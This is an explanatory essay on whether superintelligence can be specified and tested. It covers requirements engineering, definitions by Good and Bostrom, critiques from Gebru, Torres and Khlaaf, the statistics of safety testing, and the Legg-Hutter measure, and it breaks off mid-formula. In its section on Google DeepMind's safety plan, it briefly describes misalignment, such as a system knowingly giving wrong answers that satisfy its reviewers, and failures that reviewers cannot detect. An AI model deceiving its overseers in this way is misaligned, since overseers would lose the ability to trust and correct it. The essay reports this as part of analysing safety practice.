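# Can "superintelligence" be defined precisely enough for an engineering specification?

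## What an engineering specification requires and what "superintelligence" means

Superintelligence is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its best-known definition in *Superintelligence* (2014). The term has since spread from philosophy to company plans, forecasts and draft laws, where people use it for practical purposes such as stating what a laboratory is trying to build and deciding when a safeguard should apply. They disagree about whether the usual definitions are precise enough for these purposes.

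In engineering, "precise enough" has a fairly exact meaning. One person must be able to build from the written description, and another must be able to check the result. Requirements engineers have spent decades working out what such a description must contain, and their criteria can be used to judge definitions of "superintelligence".

### Requirements and specifications

A requirement is a statement of what must be true in the world once a system is in use. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines it as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. A specification describes a system's behaviour precisely enough to build to and to check against. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the software engineer Michael Jackson distinguishes a specification from a requirement by whether a programmer could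 build the machine from it without learning anything more about the world around the machine.

Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification with an automatic controller that releases a car's handbrake when the driver pulls away. The requirement is that the handbrake shall release if the engine speed physically rises. The specification is that the software variable for the handbrake shall have the value "off" whenever the variable for the engine has the value "up". The specification covers only these signals between the software and the car, and nothing in the software guarantees that they match the state of the physical engine and brake.

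Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how the two kinds of statement fit together in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Students still learn its vocabulary, for instance from the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. A requirement there is a wish about the environment, and domain knowledge is a statement of how the environment behaves with or without the machine. A specification is a wish that builders can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. In van Lamsweerde's notation the relation is:

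SPEC, ASM, DOM ⊨ REQ

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". If the machine meets its specification (SPEC), the assumptions about the world hold (ASM), and the fixed facts of the domain, such as the laws of physics, hold (DOM), then the requirement (REQ) must be true. Van Lamsweerde adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with each other. Contradictory premises would entail any requirement. Zave values the framework because it lets engineers determine exactly when they have completed the work on requirements.

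The handbrake argument assumes that the engine variable is "up" exactly when the engine speed has risen, and that the brake variable is "off" exactly when the brake has released. Replacing the variables with these physical facts turns the specification into the requirement. The logic is sound, but the car is still dangerous because starting the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't want to move. The designer wanted the brake to release when the driver wants to go, and had assumed that a rise in engine speed meant the driver was pressing the accelerator.

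Lufthansa flight 2904 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 through an error of the same kind, which the textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* traces. The requirement was that the thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the ground, must never engage in the air. Software cannot observe "in the air" directly, so the designers chose a stand-in. The plane counted as landed if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. But the wheels slid on the wet runway and wind kept the weight off one landing gear, so for several seconds neither condition held and the software blocked the reversers, as specified.

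In engineering, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks the specification against what people need. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), phrases these checks as "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" The Warsaw software would pass verification but fail validation. Engineers also apply both words to the text of a requirement before any system exists. *System Requirements Definition*, by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, distinguishes this use from the checks on a finished system. Verifying a requirement means checking whether it is well formed, and validating it means checking whether it conveys what the stakeholders intended.

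### The marks of a good requirement

The criteria for a well-formed requirement are largely settled. *Stakeholder Requirements Definition* (Faisandier, Roedler and colleagues) adapts nine characteristics from the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, and INCOSE lists the same nine. A good requirement is necessary, appropriately detailed, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct, and consistent with an approved template. The 2018 edition of the standard, confirmed in April 2025, keeps a clause on the characteristics of individual requirements.

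Take a requirement for a car's brakes, with figures chosen only for illustration:

*When the driver fully presses the brake pedal at 100 km/h on dry, level asphalt, the car shall stop within 45 metres in at least 99 of 100 trials.*

The stopping-distance requirement is necessary because a car could meet every other requirement on the list and still fail to stop. It is singular because it concerns only stopping distance. Its level of detail is appropriate because it does not mention discs, drums or hydraulic fluid, and INCOSE advises writers to leave the implementation open unless they have a reason to constrain it. Whether it is correct depends on the need behind it. If the need is for drivers to avoid collisions, the distance the car covers before the driver's foot reaches the pedal also matters, and that requires a further requirement.

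Stopping from 100 km/h in 45 metres is feasible. It requires an average deceleration of about 8.6 metres per second squared, slightly less than the acceleration of gravity, and good tyres can supply that on dry asphalt. A requirement to stop in 10 metres would be just as clear and testable, but ordinary road tyres could not meet it because it needs a deceleration of nearly four times the acceleration of gravity.

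The sentence is incomplete. It omits the load in the car, the wear on the tyres and the temperature of the brakes. An engineer would add these or refer to a test procedure that fixes them. Real rules specify such conditions in detail. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), even defines ambient illumination as the light at the test surface, excluding any light from the test vehicle.

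Even the pass rate is ambiguous. "99 of 100 trials" may mean a result on the test track or a long-run rate over the life of the car, and these can differ. A car that stops in time on only 98% of occasions has about a 40% chance of passing a single test of 100 trials. Van Lamsweerde notes that requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases" make the argument from specification to requirement much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

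Several of the marks depend on operational definitions, which state the procedure for deciding whether a term applies. Van Lamsweerde's example is the word "raising": an engine's speed counts as raising if it increases by some amount X above the neutral level. Once someone specifies X, a mechanic with a rev counter can settle any dispute. Katz and colleagues similarly define the "warm" setting on an imaginary coffee maker as 96°C, give or take two degrees. The designers chose that meaning of "warm" based on consumer research and safety regulations, and recorded their reasons.

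A definition of this sort is neither true nor false, as van Lamsweerde points out, but engineers still have to check whether it is accurate, complete and adequate. The Warsaw designers' operational definition of "on the ground" included numbers but was still inadequate.

### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

Good's and Bostrom's definitions differ in ways that matter to an engineer. Neither man was writing a specification, though, so it would be unfair to judge the definitions as if they were specifications.

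Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must far surpass the best person at every intellectual activity. Good needed that breadth to argue that the machine could set off what he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Read strictly, the definition excludes a machine that outdoes everyone at physics, law and engineering but falls short of one gifted person at composing string quartets, although that machine might well set off the explosion.

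Bostrom defines superintelligence more loosely, as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows exceptions, such as composing string quartets. "Humans" no longer has to mean the cleverest human, though many readers take it that way, and "of interest" does not specify whose interest counts. Bostrom also deliberately leaves the implementation open, so a digital computer, a network of machines or living tissue would qualify if it performed well enough. The definition specifies what the intellect achieves and not how it works internally, as INCOSE recommends for requirements.

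Each definition also conflicts with another INCOSE rule. INCOSE warns against absolutes that nobody can achieve, such as "all" and "every", and Good's definition uses "all". It also warns against vague quantities such as "nearly" and "almost always", which are similar to "virtually all" in the other definition. A writer who softens a claim to satisfy the first rule tends to break the second. INCOSE instead recommends a measurable target with a range of values, and neither author gives one for "far" or "greatly".

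Superintelligence is also distinct from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Both require breadth, but superintelligence, as Good and Bostrom define it, also requires a large margin over human ability. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is neither, because it excels in only one domain. An AGI that did most office work about as well as the people who do it now would have the breadth but not the margin. Definitions of AGI vary as much as definitions of superintelligence do, and some recent authors place both on a single graded scale. The requirements engineers Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, prefer the term "superintelligence safety" to "AGI safety" because they worry more about an intelligence explosion than about generality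 itself.

### "The system shall be more intelligent than humans"

Suppose a customer's contract with an engineer includes the requirement *the system shall be more intelligent than humans*. The sentence conforms to the template, with a named subject and a "shall", and it does not dictate a design. But it has obvious problems with most of the other criteria.

A requirement that a system be more intelligent than humans is ambiguous, because both "intelligent" and "humans" can be read in several ways. It is also incomplete, since it states no conditions. Whether it is singular depends on whether intelligence is one quality or several, which researchers have debated for more than a century. Nobody can judge its feasibility without knowing which tasks it covers. If the tasks are arithmetic, a pocket calculator already meets the requirement. If they are all the intellectual activities in I. J.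 Good's definition, the engineer cannot promise to deliver the system at any price. Whether the requirement is necessary and correct depends on what the customer needs. NASA advises writers of requirements to ask what is the worst that could happen if they left the requirement out. A customer who wants new antibiotics might be better served by a requirement about antibiotics.

The other criteria for a specification all come down to verifiability. To test the sentence, an engineer would have to supply at least seven things it leaves out, each of which can be read leniently or strictly.

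| Missing parameter | A lenient reading | A strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans | The median adult | The best specialist in each field, or a large organisation |
| Which tasks | Written questions with known answers | Every kind of intellectual work |
| What tools | The system has a search engine and can run code; the people work unaided | Both sides have the same tools, including other AI systems |
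| What time and cost | The system may spend as much as it likes | The system must keep to the human's deadline and budget |
| What margin | Ahead slightly more often than not | So far ahead that no human effort closes the gap |
| How results combine | An average over all tasks | Ahead on each task separately |
| What test decides | A fixed set of tasks that the developer scores | New tasks that outsiders set and score |

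The choices interact, and some that seem minor can change whether a system qualifies. Suppose the best human scores 1 on each of ten tasks, and a system scores 3 on nine of them and 0.2 on the tenth. Its plain average is 2.72, well above the human score. If the tenth task carries nine-tenths of the weight, the average falls to 0.48, less than half the human score. If the system must beat the best human on every task, it fails regardless of the weights. Nothing in the original sentence favours one of these rules over another.

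Unlike a braking distance of forty-five metres, human performance changes over time as people train, organise themselves and get better tools. A specification that uses humans as the reference group therefore needs a date as well as a description of the people. It also needs to state whether a specialist working with an AI assistant still counts as part of that group.

An engineer could fill in all seven blanks, for example: *The system shall outscore the best of twenty specialists in the relevant field by at least 20% of the available marks on at least 475 of 500 new tasks. An outside body shall draw the tasks from professional practice, and the system and the specialists shall have the same tools, budget and eight-hour limit.* The numbers are invented, but the requirement is testable in principle, and a system would either pass or fail. Verification would be expensive but would otherwise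 be ordinary engineering work.

Validation would be harder. Readers of Good or Bostrom could object that a machine might pass this test without being superintelligent, for example if it were hopeless at year-long projects or at problems that no profession has yet taken up. Others might object that a system could fail the test and still be superintelligent in every way that matters to them. The 500 tasks would be a proxy for superintelligence, as 72 knots of wheel speed was a proxy for being on the ground. Engineers use proxies constantly, and the proxies are usually reliable. But an engineer needs a reason to believe that this one is reliable in the conditions of use, and that reason belongs among the assumptions in Zave and Jackson's relation.

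### What the definition is for

How precisely "superintelligence" must be defined depends on how the term is used. It has four common uses, and an argument about one often doesn't help with another.

As a *design target*, superintelligence gives a team a goal to work towards. Faisandier and colleagues list guiding design among the main purposes of system requirements. To guide design, the team must be able to tell which of two prototypes is closer to the goal, but it can start work without knowing exactly where the goal begins. Similarly, brake designers can work on shortening stopping distances before anyone sets the required distance at 45 metres.

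An *acceptance test* decides whether a finished system is what the customer ordered. It requires every blank in the table to be filled, because two parties with money at stake will read the sentence differently if they can. The test must also produce a verdict at a definite time.

A *safety requirement* limits what a system may do, or obliges its builders to have protections in place. Kaindl and Ferdigg argue that, for safety purposes, engineers may set aside requirements on a system's superintelligent abilities and write constraints on it instead. They want those constraints in place before the system becomes superintelligent, since the change might come suddenly. For this purpose, an indicator of superintelligence may be useless if it responds too late, but an early response may be tolerable. Kaindl and Ferdigg also see a gap in current practice, because functional safety engineers mostly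 look for hazards that arise when a function fails, whereas a superintelligent system could create hazards even when every function works as designed.

A *legal trigger* is the condition under which a duty or prohibition applies. It needs a test that outsiders can carry out and a court can review, and it must still work when companies have a reason to stay just under the threshold. Legislators often use something easy to measure as a proxy for what concerns them. For example, the US emergency-braking standard applies to cars, trucks and buses with a gross weight rating of up to 4,536 kilograms. A truck rated one kilogram higher poses the same kind of hazard, but anyone can check whether the standard covers it.

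People hold five main views on whether "superintelligence" can be defined precisely enough for an engineering specification. One is that a system with no defined task cannot be specified or tested, however much other detail an engineer adds. Another is that intelligence already has a mathematical definition, as average success over all computable tasks with more weight on the simpler ones. A third is that superintelligence can be defined by comparison with human performance, by naming the people, the tasks and the margin. Many who build AI systems believe they can make progress without defining it in advance. Finally, some hold that the word names a danger and not a product, so its definition must be clear enough for people to guard against the danger, even if engineers could not build from it.

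## The view that a system with no defined task cannot be specified or tested

Some AI researchers and safety engineers hold that nobody can write a testable specification for a machine meant to do everything, because every test needs a task. They make this argument mostly about AGI, but it applies at least as strongly to superintelligence, which is meant to be just as broad. The argument mainly concerns the acceptance test and the safety requirement.

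### Gebru and Torres's argument

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who published it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary that shares the paper's title, quotes their charge that the pursuit of AGI has produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". Their engineering argument has two premises and a conclusion:

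1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers compare its behaviour with a defined task, under defined operating conditions.
2. AGI, as its builders describe it, can do any task in any environment, so it has no defined task or operating conditions.
3. Therefore no set of tests is adequate to show that an AGI is safe.

Gebru and Torres want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI. In the Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’*, Gebru is quoted calling the attempt to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice". The rest of Gebru and Torres's paper is a history. According to DAIR, Gebru's research institute, it traces much of the motivation for AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

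The first premise reflects standard engineering practice. A braking requirement specifies a speed and a road surface, so a test on ice can't show whether a car meets a requirement for dry road. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a system will do what its makers intend, without unacceptable risk, "while operating within its defined scope". If a system has no scope, Zave and Jackson's relation is missing the requirement on the right-hand side and much of the domain knowledge on the left.

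Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the practice of safety engineering. Engineers of self-driving cars write down an "operational design domain", the specific conditions in which the car should behave properly, and look for hazards within it. One resulting safety requirement, in Khlaaf's example, is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers could not write this requirement without knowing that the machine would be on a road with lanes and other traffic. They also define risk as a combination of a hazard's severity and its likelihood, and the likelihood depends on where and how often people use the system. Khlaaf therefore calls the evaluation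 of general models with no such domain "intractable", and points out that engineers have no method for assuring a "generic" vehicle either.

The second premise is open to more dispute. Gebru and Torres have in mind descriptions such as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) repeats from their paper. Many definitions are more modest and refer to "most" or "nearly all" cognitive tasks. These don't help a tester much, because they allow exceptions without naming them and so still don't provide a list of tasks to test.

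Khlaaf also objects to the vagueness of the term AGI. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety plan for AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). Khlaaf told the news site TechCrunch that the concept was too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", according to the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that a strict definition "is not central to our argument" and that the approach could apply to several definitions (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). Google used more than one definition itself. The plan assumes a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, while Google's announcement of the plan (Google, 2025) described AGI as at least as capable as humans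 at most cognitive tasks.

A better definition could answer Khlaaf's complaint about vagueness without answering Gebru and Torres's argument. The hypothetical requirement that a system outscore twenty specialists on 475 of 500 new tasks is precise enough for rigorous evaluation, but passing would show little about how safely the system behaves on work unlike those tasks.

### How many trials a safety test needs

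Elementary statistics shows how much evidence a test can supply, and on what conditions. Suppose a buyer requires that a system fail less than once in 10,000 uses, and a tester wants to show this with 95% confidence. Call the true failure rate *p*. If every trial is an independent draw from the uses the system will meet, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester needs *n* large enough that a system at the limit would rarely get through:

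(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 29,956. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses, or more often, would get through about 30,000 trials without a failure at most one time in twenty. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. A limit of one failure in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the original one-in-10,000 claim.

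Thirty thousand trials are quick to run if each lasts seconds and a program can mark the answer. If a specialist needs an hour to check each result, the checking alone would take one person nearly 17 years at 1,800 working hours a year. Developers with enough money could still pay for that. The condition that trials be independent draws from real use is harder to meet, because money doesn't supply the distribution to draw from.

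A tester might run all 30,000 trials on business letters and see no failures. Suppose that after release, 99% of users ask for letters and 1% ask about drug doses, where the system fails one time in twenty. Its overall failure rate is then five in 10,000, five times the limit, and no number of trials on business letters would have revealed it. If the tester had drawn the 30,000 trials from the real mix of uses, about 15 would have failed, and the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than one in three million.

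A low overall failure rate can also hide a high one in a rare use. A buyer might reasonably demand fewer than one failure in 10,000 for each kind of use separately. With 1,000 kinds, that takes 30 million trials without a failure. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 results together, the tester needs about 99,000 such trials of each kind, or 99 million in total. A specification for a system meant to do anything doesn't list the kinds of use, so the tester cannot calculate how many trials are needed.

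A product on the market does have a distribution of uses, so the argument against testing is weaker here. A developer can record what people ask for, sample 30,000 requests and have experts check the answers. But the result covers only past uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people use general-purpose systems for many tasks, often unanticipated ones, which makes it hard to assure safety across all of them. A good test result may also change the distribution, since people give more serious work to a system they have come to trust. The developer also has to expose real users to the system before it can collect the sample. Shah and colleagues accept this for most risks, where developers can release a system in stages, watch for harm and correct it. They reject it for harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because waiting for the first one would be too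 dangerous.

The calculation doesn't apply to attackers. Someone who wants a system to fail searches for a request that causes a failure and then repeats it, rather than drawing requests at random. A system that fails once in 10,000 ordinary requests can fail almost every time for that person.

Khlaaf would object to the calculation even for a narrow program. Hardware parts fail at random, through wear or radiation, at rates engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, because a design error produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Khlaaf argues that counting failures as if they were random is technically infeasible for software components and does little to uncover the design error. In the 30,000-trial test, the only reliable randomness is in the choice of uses, so repeating one request 30,000 times would prove very little. Her objection makes the rule of three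 a best case. It also means that some of the difficulty comes from software in general rather than from breadth.

Unlike an ordinary product, a superintelligence may fail in ways that its reviewers don't recognise. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and supervisor widens. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, the tester needs 300,000 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000. No number of trials is enough if there is a kind of failure that reviewers can't notice at all.

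### Vague goals and poor measurements

The statistical problem arises when a system is ready for testing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address an earlier stage, when researchers choose what to build. They argue that the research community should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal because the term aggravates six "traps". One trap, Presuming Value-Neutrality, is treating goals as purely technical when they rest on political or ethical choices. Another, Normalized Exclusion, is leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of those choices. The other four, which concern goals and measurement more directly, are the Illusion of Consensus, Supercharging Bad Science, the Goal Lottery and Generality Debt.

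An Illusion of Consensus arises when people share a word and assume that they share a goal. For example, two laboratories may both announce that they are building AGI but have different machines in mind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when the shared word hides the disagreement, so that nobody settles it before the work begins. They don't object to contested words as such, since researchers also disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean and often learn something about their conflicting values from the disagreement.

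The section "Supercharging Bad Science" argues that if a goal is underspecified, almost any result can count as progress towards it, and no result counts against it. The measurements also lose external validity, meaning that they may not correspond to what they are supposed to measure in the world. For example, one group of researchers described a model's ability to link particular objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that it had much to do with human imagination. Vague goals also blur the difference between exploring data for ideas and testing a hypothesis fixed in advance, so researchers can present a chance discovery as a confirmed prediction. For an engineer, this is the Warsaw problem again, because nobody has checked what the measured proxy represents.

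A Goal Lottery occurs when researchers adopt goals because of luck, money or fashion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the pursuit of record scores on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers reputation and funding even though the scores often predict performance in real applications poorly. They also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition is very easy to verify, since accountants could apply it, but a company might earn the money with a narrow product, or build a brilliant general system and lose money on it. The definition may work well for both companies in a contract, but an engineer could learn almost nothing from it about what to build.

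Generality Debt is the closest of the traps to Gebru and Torres's argument. The name plays on "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. Developers incur Generality Debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, which require different tests. A system that can already perform many predefined tasks needs a test on those tasks. A system that people could train for any task needs a test of how well and how quickly it learns new ones. A claim that a system handles "unseen" data requires proof that the data was absent from its training. A developer who promises generality without saying which kind has also put off choosing a test.

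They first recommend that researchers use "highly specific" language about scientific, engineering and societal goals. Without it, they argue, the people who build a system decide in practice what the goal meant, and outsiders may be mistaken about which goal the system met. They also recommend pursuing many goals at once and involving more people in choosing them.

Specific language solves less than the recommendation suggests. The $100 billion threshold is highly specific, and record-chasing is common on narrow benchmarks with exact scoring rules. Precision makes a goal checkable, but someone still has to validate it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, and they concede that they cannot rule out success. They reject this option mainly because a single grand goal crowds out specific and varied ones, the word attracts hype however carefully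 researchers define it, and attention moves from people's needs to the technology. Those are reasons for a research community to choose other goals, but they don't show that an engineer could not write a testable definition.

### General-purpose computers and licensed professionals

Manufacturers sell general-purpose computers without testing every program that customers might run, and governments license doctors and drivers without watching them treat every disease or drive every road. Both practices look like counterexamples to Gebru and Torres's argument, since each relies on a limited test of something very general.

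The computer is the weaker counterexample. It can run many kinds of programs, but its processor has a narrow specification. The designers have written down the correct result for each instruction and input, so a processor that returns the wrong product for two numbers is faulty whatever the customer was calculating. Its maker also doesn't promise that every use will be safe. When engineers put the processor in an aircraft, they have to make the safety argument for the aircraft. Anyone who makes this comparison therefore concedes Khlaaf's recommendation that engineers assess risk separately for each intended use.

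A large AI model has no equivalent of the instruction manual, because nobody has written down the correct output for every request. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers could not explain in early 2025 why their models produced a given output. An AI company can still follow the computer maker's example by selling a general model as a component and leaving each customer to test the product built from it. This works only if the customer restricts what the product does, for example to drafting letters for one hospital. The same model offered to the public for any purpose has no such restriction.

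Licensing tests for people are a more serious challenge to this view. A driving test samples a few streets on one afternoon, and the examiner infers that the candidate can handle thousands of others. That inference is reasonable because examiners know that someone who stops for pedestrians in one town will very probably stop for them in the next. So a test can be adequate without covering every task if the tester has reason to expect that success on the sample carries over to the rest. Gebru and Torres's conclusion also requires the premise that testers have no such reason for AGI, which is an empirical claim about particular systems.

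Shah and colleagues themselves make a version of the licensing reply. They expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to work about as well against an AI system's mistakes as it does against people's. But they also describe some differences. Medical staff pass on important information by word of mouth, and a system that reads only the digital records may miss it and decide badly, even if it does well on written cases. An AI system can also be far better than people at one task and worse at a related one, so an examiner may misjudge which abilities go together. And when a company runs a million copies of one model, they all share its faults, whereas a million drivers make different mistakes at different times.

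Licensing also partly supports this view, because no government issues a licence to do everything. A newly qualified surgeon works under supervision, with employers who can intervene and regulators who can withdraw permission. The test is only one part of an arrangement that limits the work and catches some failures. An AI developer could copy this arrangement, but would then be giving the system a series of defined jobs, much as Gebru and Torres propose.

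### Planning by type of harm

Google DeepMind's plan gets round the missing list of tasks by sorting the ways in which a system could cause harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish four:

| Type of harm | What happens | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives answers that satisfy its reviewers but that it knows are wrong |
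| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems interact harmfully with no single one at fault | Institutions gradually hand over control to AI systems |

The categories depend on who intends the harm and who knows about it, so they apply whether the system is writing software or planning a city. Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm, mainly from misuse and misalignment. For misuse, analysts start with a particular threat and work out how someone could cause a catastrophe, which of a model's abilities would help, and how much help would matter. They use this to set a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers safeguards. Testers then give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. If it does well, the developer restricts access,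 monitors users and has a red team try to get past the protections.

None of this requires a definition of everything the system can do, or even a settled definition of AGI. An engineer can ask whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon without first deciding whether it is generally intelligent. Google's answer to Khlaaf is therefore fair as far as it goes, and the plan refutes any claim that a developer must define a general system's tasks before doing useful safety work. (Those who see superintelligence as a danger to prevent go further and specify only the outcomes they want to rule out.)

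Shah and colleagues nevertheless concede much of the first premise in their plan. They define a "safety case", using a UK Ministry of Defence standard, as a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". They also write that misalignment is the only one of the four types of risk that engineers can assess by examining the model alone, and then only for specific inputs. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, engineers have to look at how and where people use the system. One possible safety case for misalignment rests on the claim that training gave the model the goals its developers intended. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how to show that the evidence for this covers enough of the situations the model may meet after release, which is the same problem of a missing distribution of uses.

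Their thresholds also need more definition than they seem to at first. One example is whether a model "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" in a way that meaningfully increases the harm. This leaves open what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count, and Shah and colleagues say that answering such questions takes an enormous amount of analysis. Testers can't ethically run the real experiment, so they may instead check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. A poor score may also reflect clumsy testing. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times through changes such as letting it use tools and reason step by step. Shah and colleagues see no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities.

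The plan mostly excludes superintelligence. Shah and colleagues, who call the plan a roadmap and not a solution, leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work because they assume that abilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If that assumption holds, developers can design each generation of tests for systems only somewhat more capable than the last ones, and nobody has to specify superintelligence in advance. If a large jump does occur, developers may face a system that their tests were not designed for.

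### Testing for everything and testing for something

Gebru and Torres's argument is strong against the claim that anyone could test an AGI for everything, but it does much less to rule out testing for specific things. "The system is safe" can be shorthand for either a broad or a narrow claim, so the two are easy to confuse, even though the evidence needed depends on how much the claim covers.

| Claim about a general system | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it |
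|---|---|---|
| It never causes serious harm, whatever people use it for | No finite set of trials alone | One serious failure |
| It makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of one hospital's discharge letters | About 30,000 letters from that hospital, correctly checked, with no serious error | Clearly more errors than that rate allows |
| It can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack | One success in a controlled setting | Repeated failure despite determined efforts to help it, and even then only provisionally |

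The hospital claim can serve as a safety requirement even though the model behind the letters can do many other things, but it stays valid only while the hospital, the model and the safeguards stay roughly the same. A company would need the first claim before it offered a system for every purpose with a general assurance of safety, and testing can't support that claim. An untested use isn't necessarily dangerous, so it is too quick to infer a fault in the system from a lack of proof, as "unscoped and thus unsafe" does. The lack of proof is still a good reason for an engineer to delay releasing the system. A proof based on the model's internal workings could in principle cover untested inputs, but Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that researchers were far from one.

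An acceptance test for superintelligence is in some ways easier to pass than a safety test, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. Suppose the buyer and the builder agree that a system qualifies if it far outperforms the best humans on at least 95% of tasks. If it does so on all 59 tasks that a tester picks at random, the buyer can be 95% confident that it meets the standard. Raising the standard to 99% of tasks, with the same confidence, requires 299. These are small numbers, even if each comparison is expensive to run. But the tester needs a list of tasks to pick from. Someone has to decide what goes on it, whether composing a string quartet counts as one task or fifty, and how to add tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

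## The view that intelligence has a mathematical definition

Testing a system on a fair sample of tasks requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) provides both. The list contains every task that a computer program could set, and a task counts for more if a shorter program can set it. Any agent then gets a single number, the Legg–Hutter score. On this view, intelligence already has an exact definition, and a superintelligence is a system with a very high score. The claim matters most for the design target and the acceptance test, because both depend on knowing which of two systems is more capable.

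### From a phrase to a formula

Legg and Hutter looked for the common core of psychologists' definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head on every toss, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggest that practically any problem fits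 this framework, including writing an award-winning novel.

An agent's success in one environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there. Which agent earns more can depend on the number of rounds. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want a separate parameter for how much later rewards count, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

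Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, because nobody could run a test in any other kind. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which an examiner would mark wrong. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason like the examiner to do better on average, so they give simpler environments more weight.

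They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power of −K. The score of an agent π is the sum, over all computable environments μ, of weight times expected reward:

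Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

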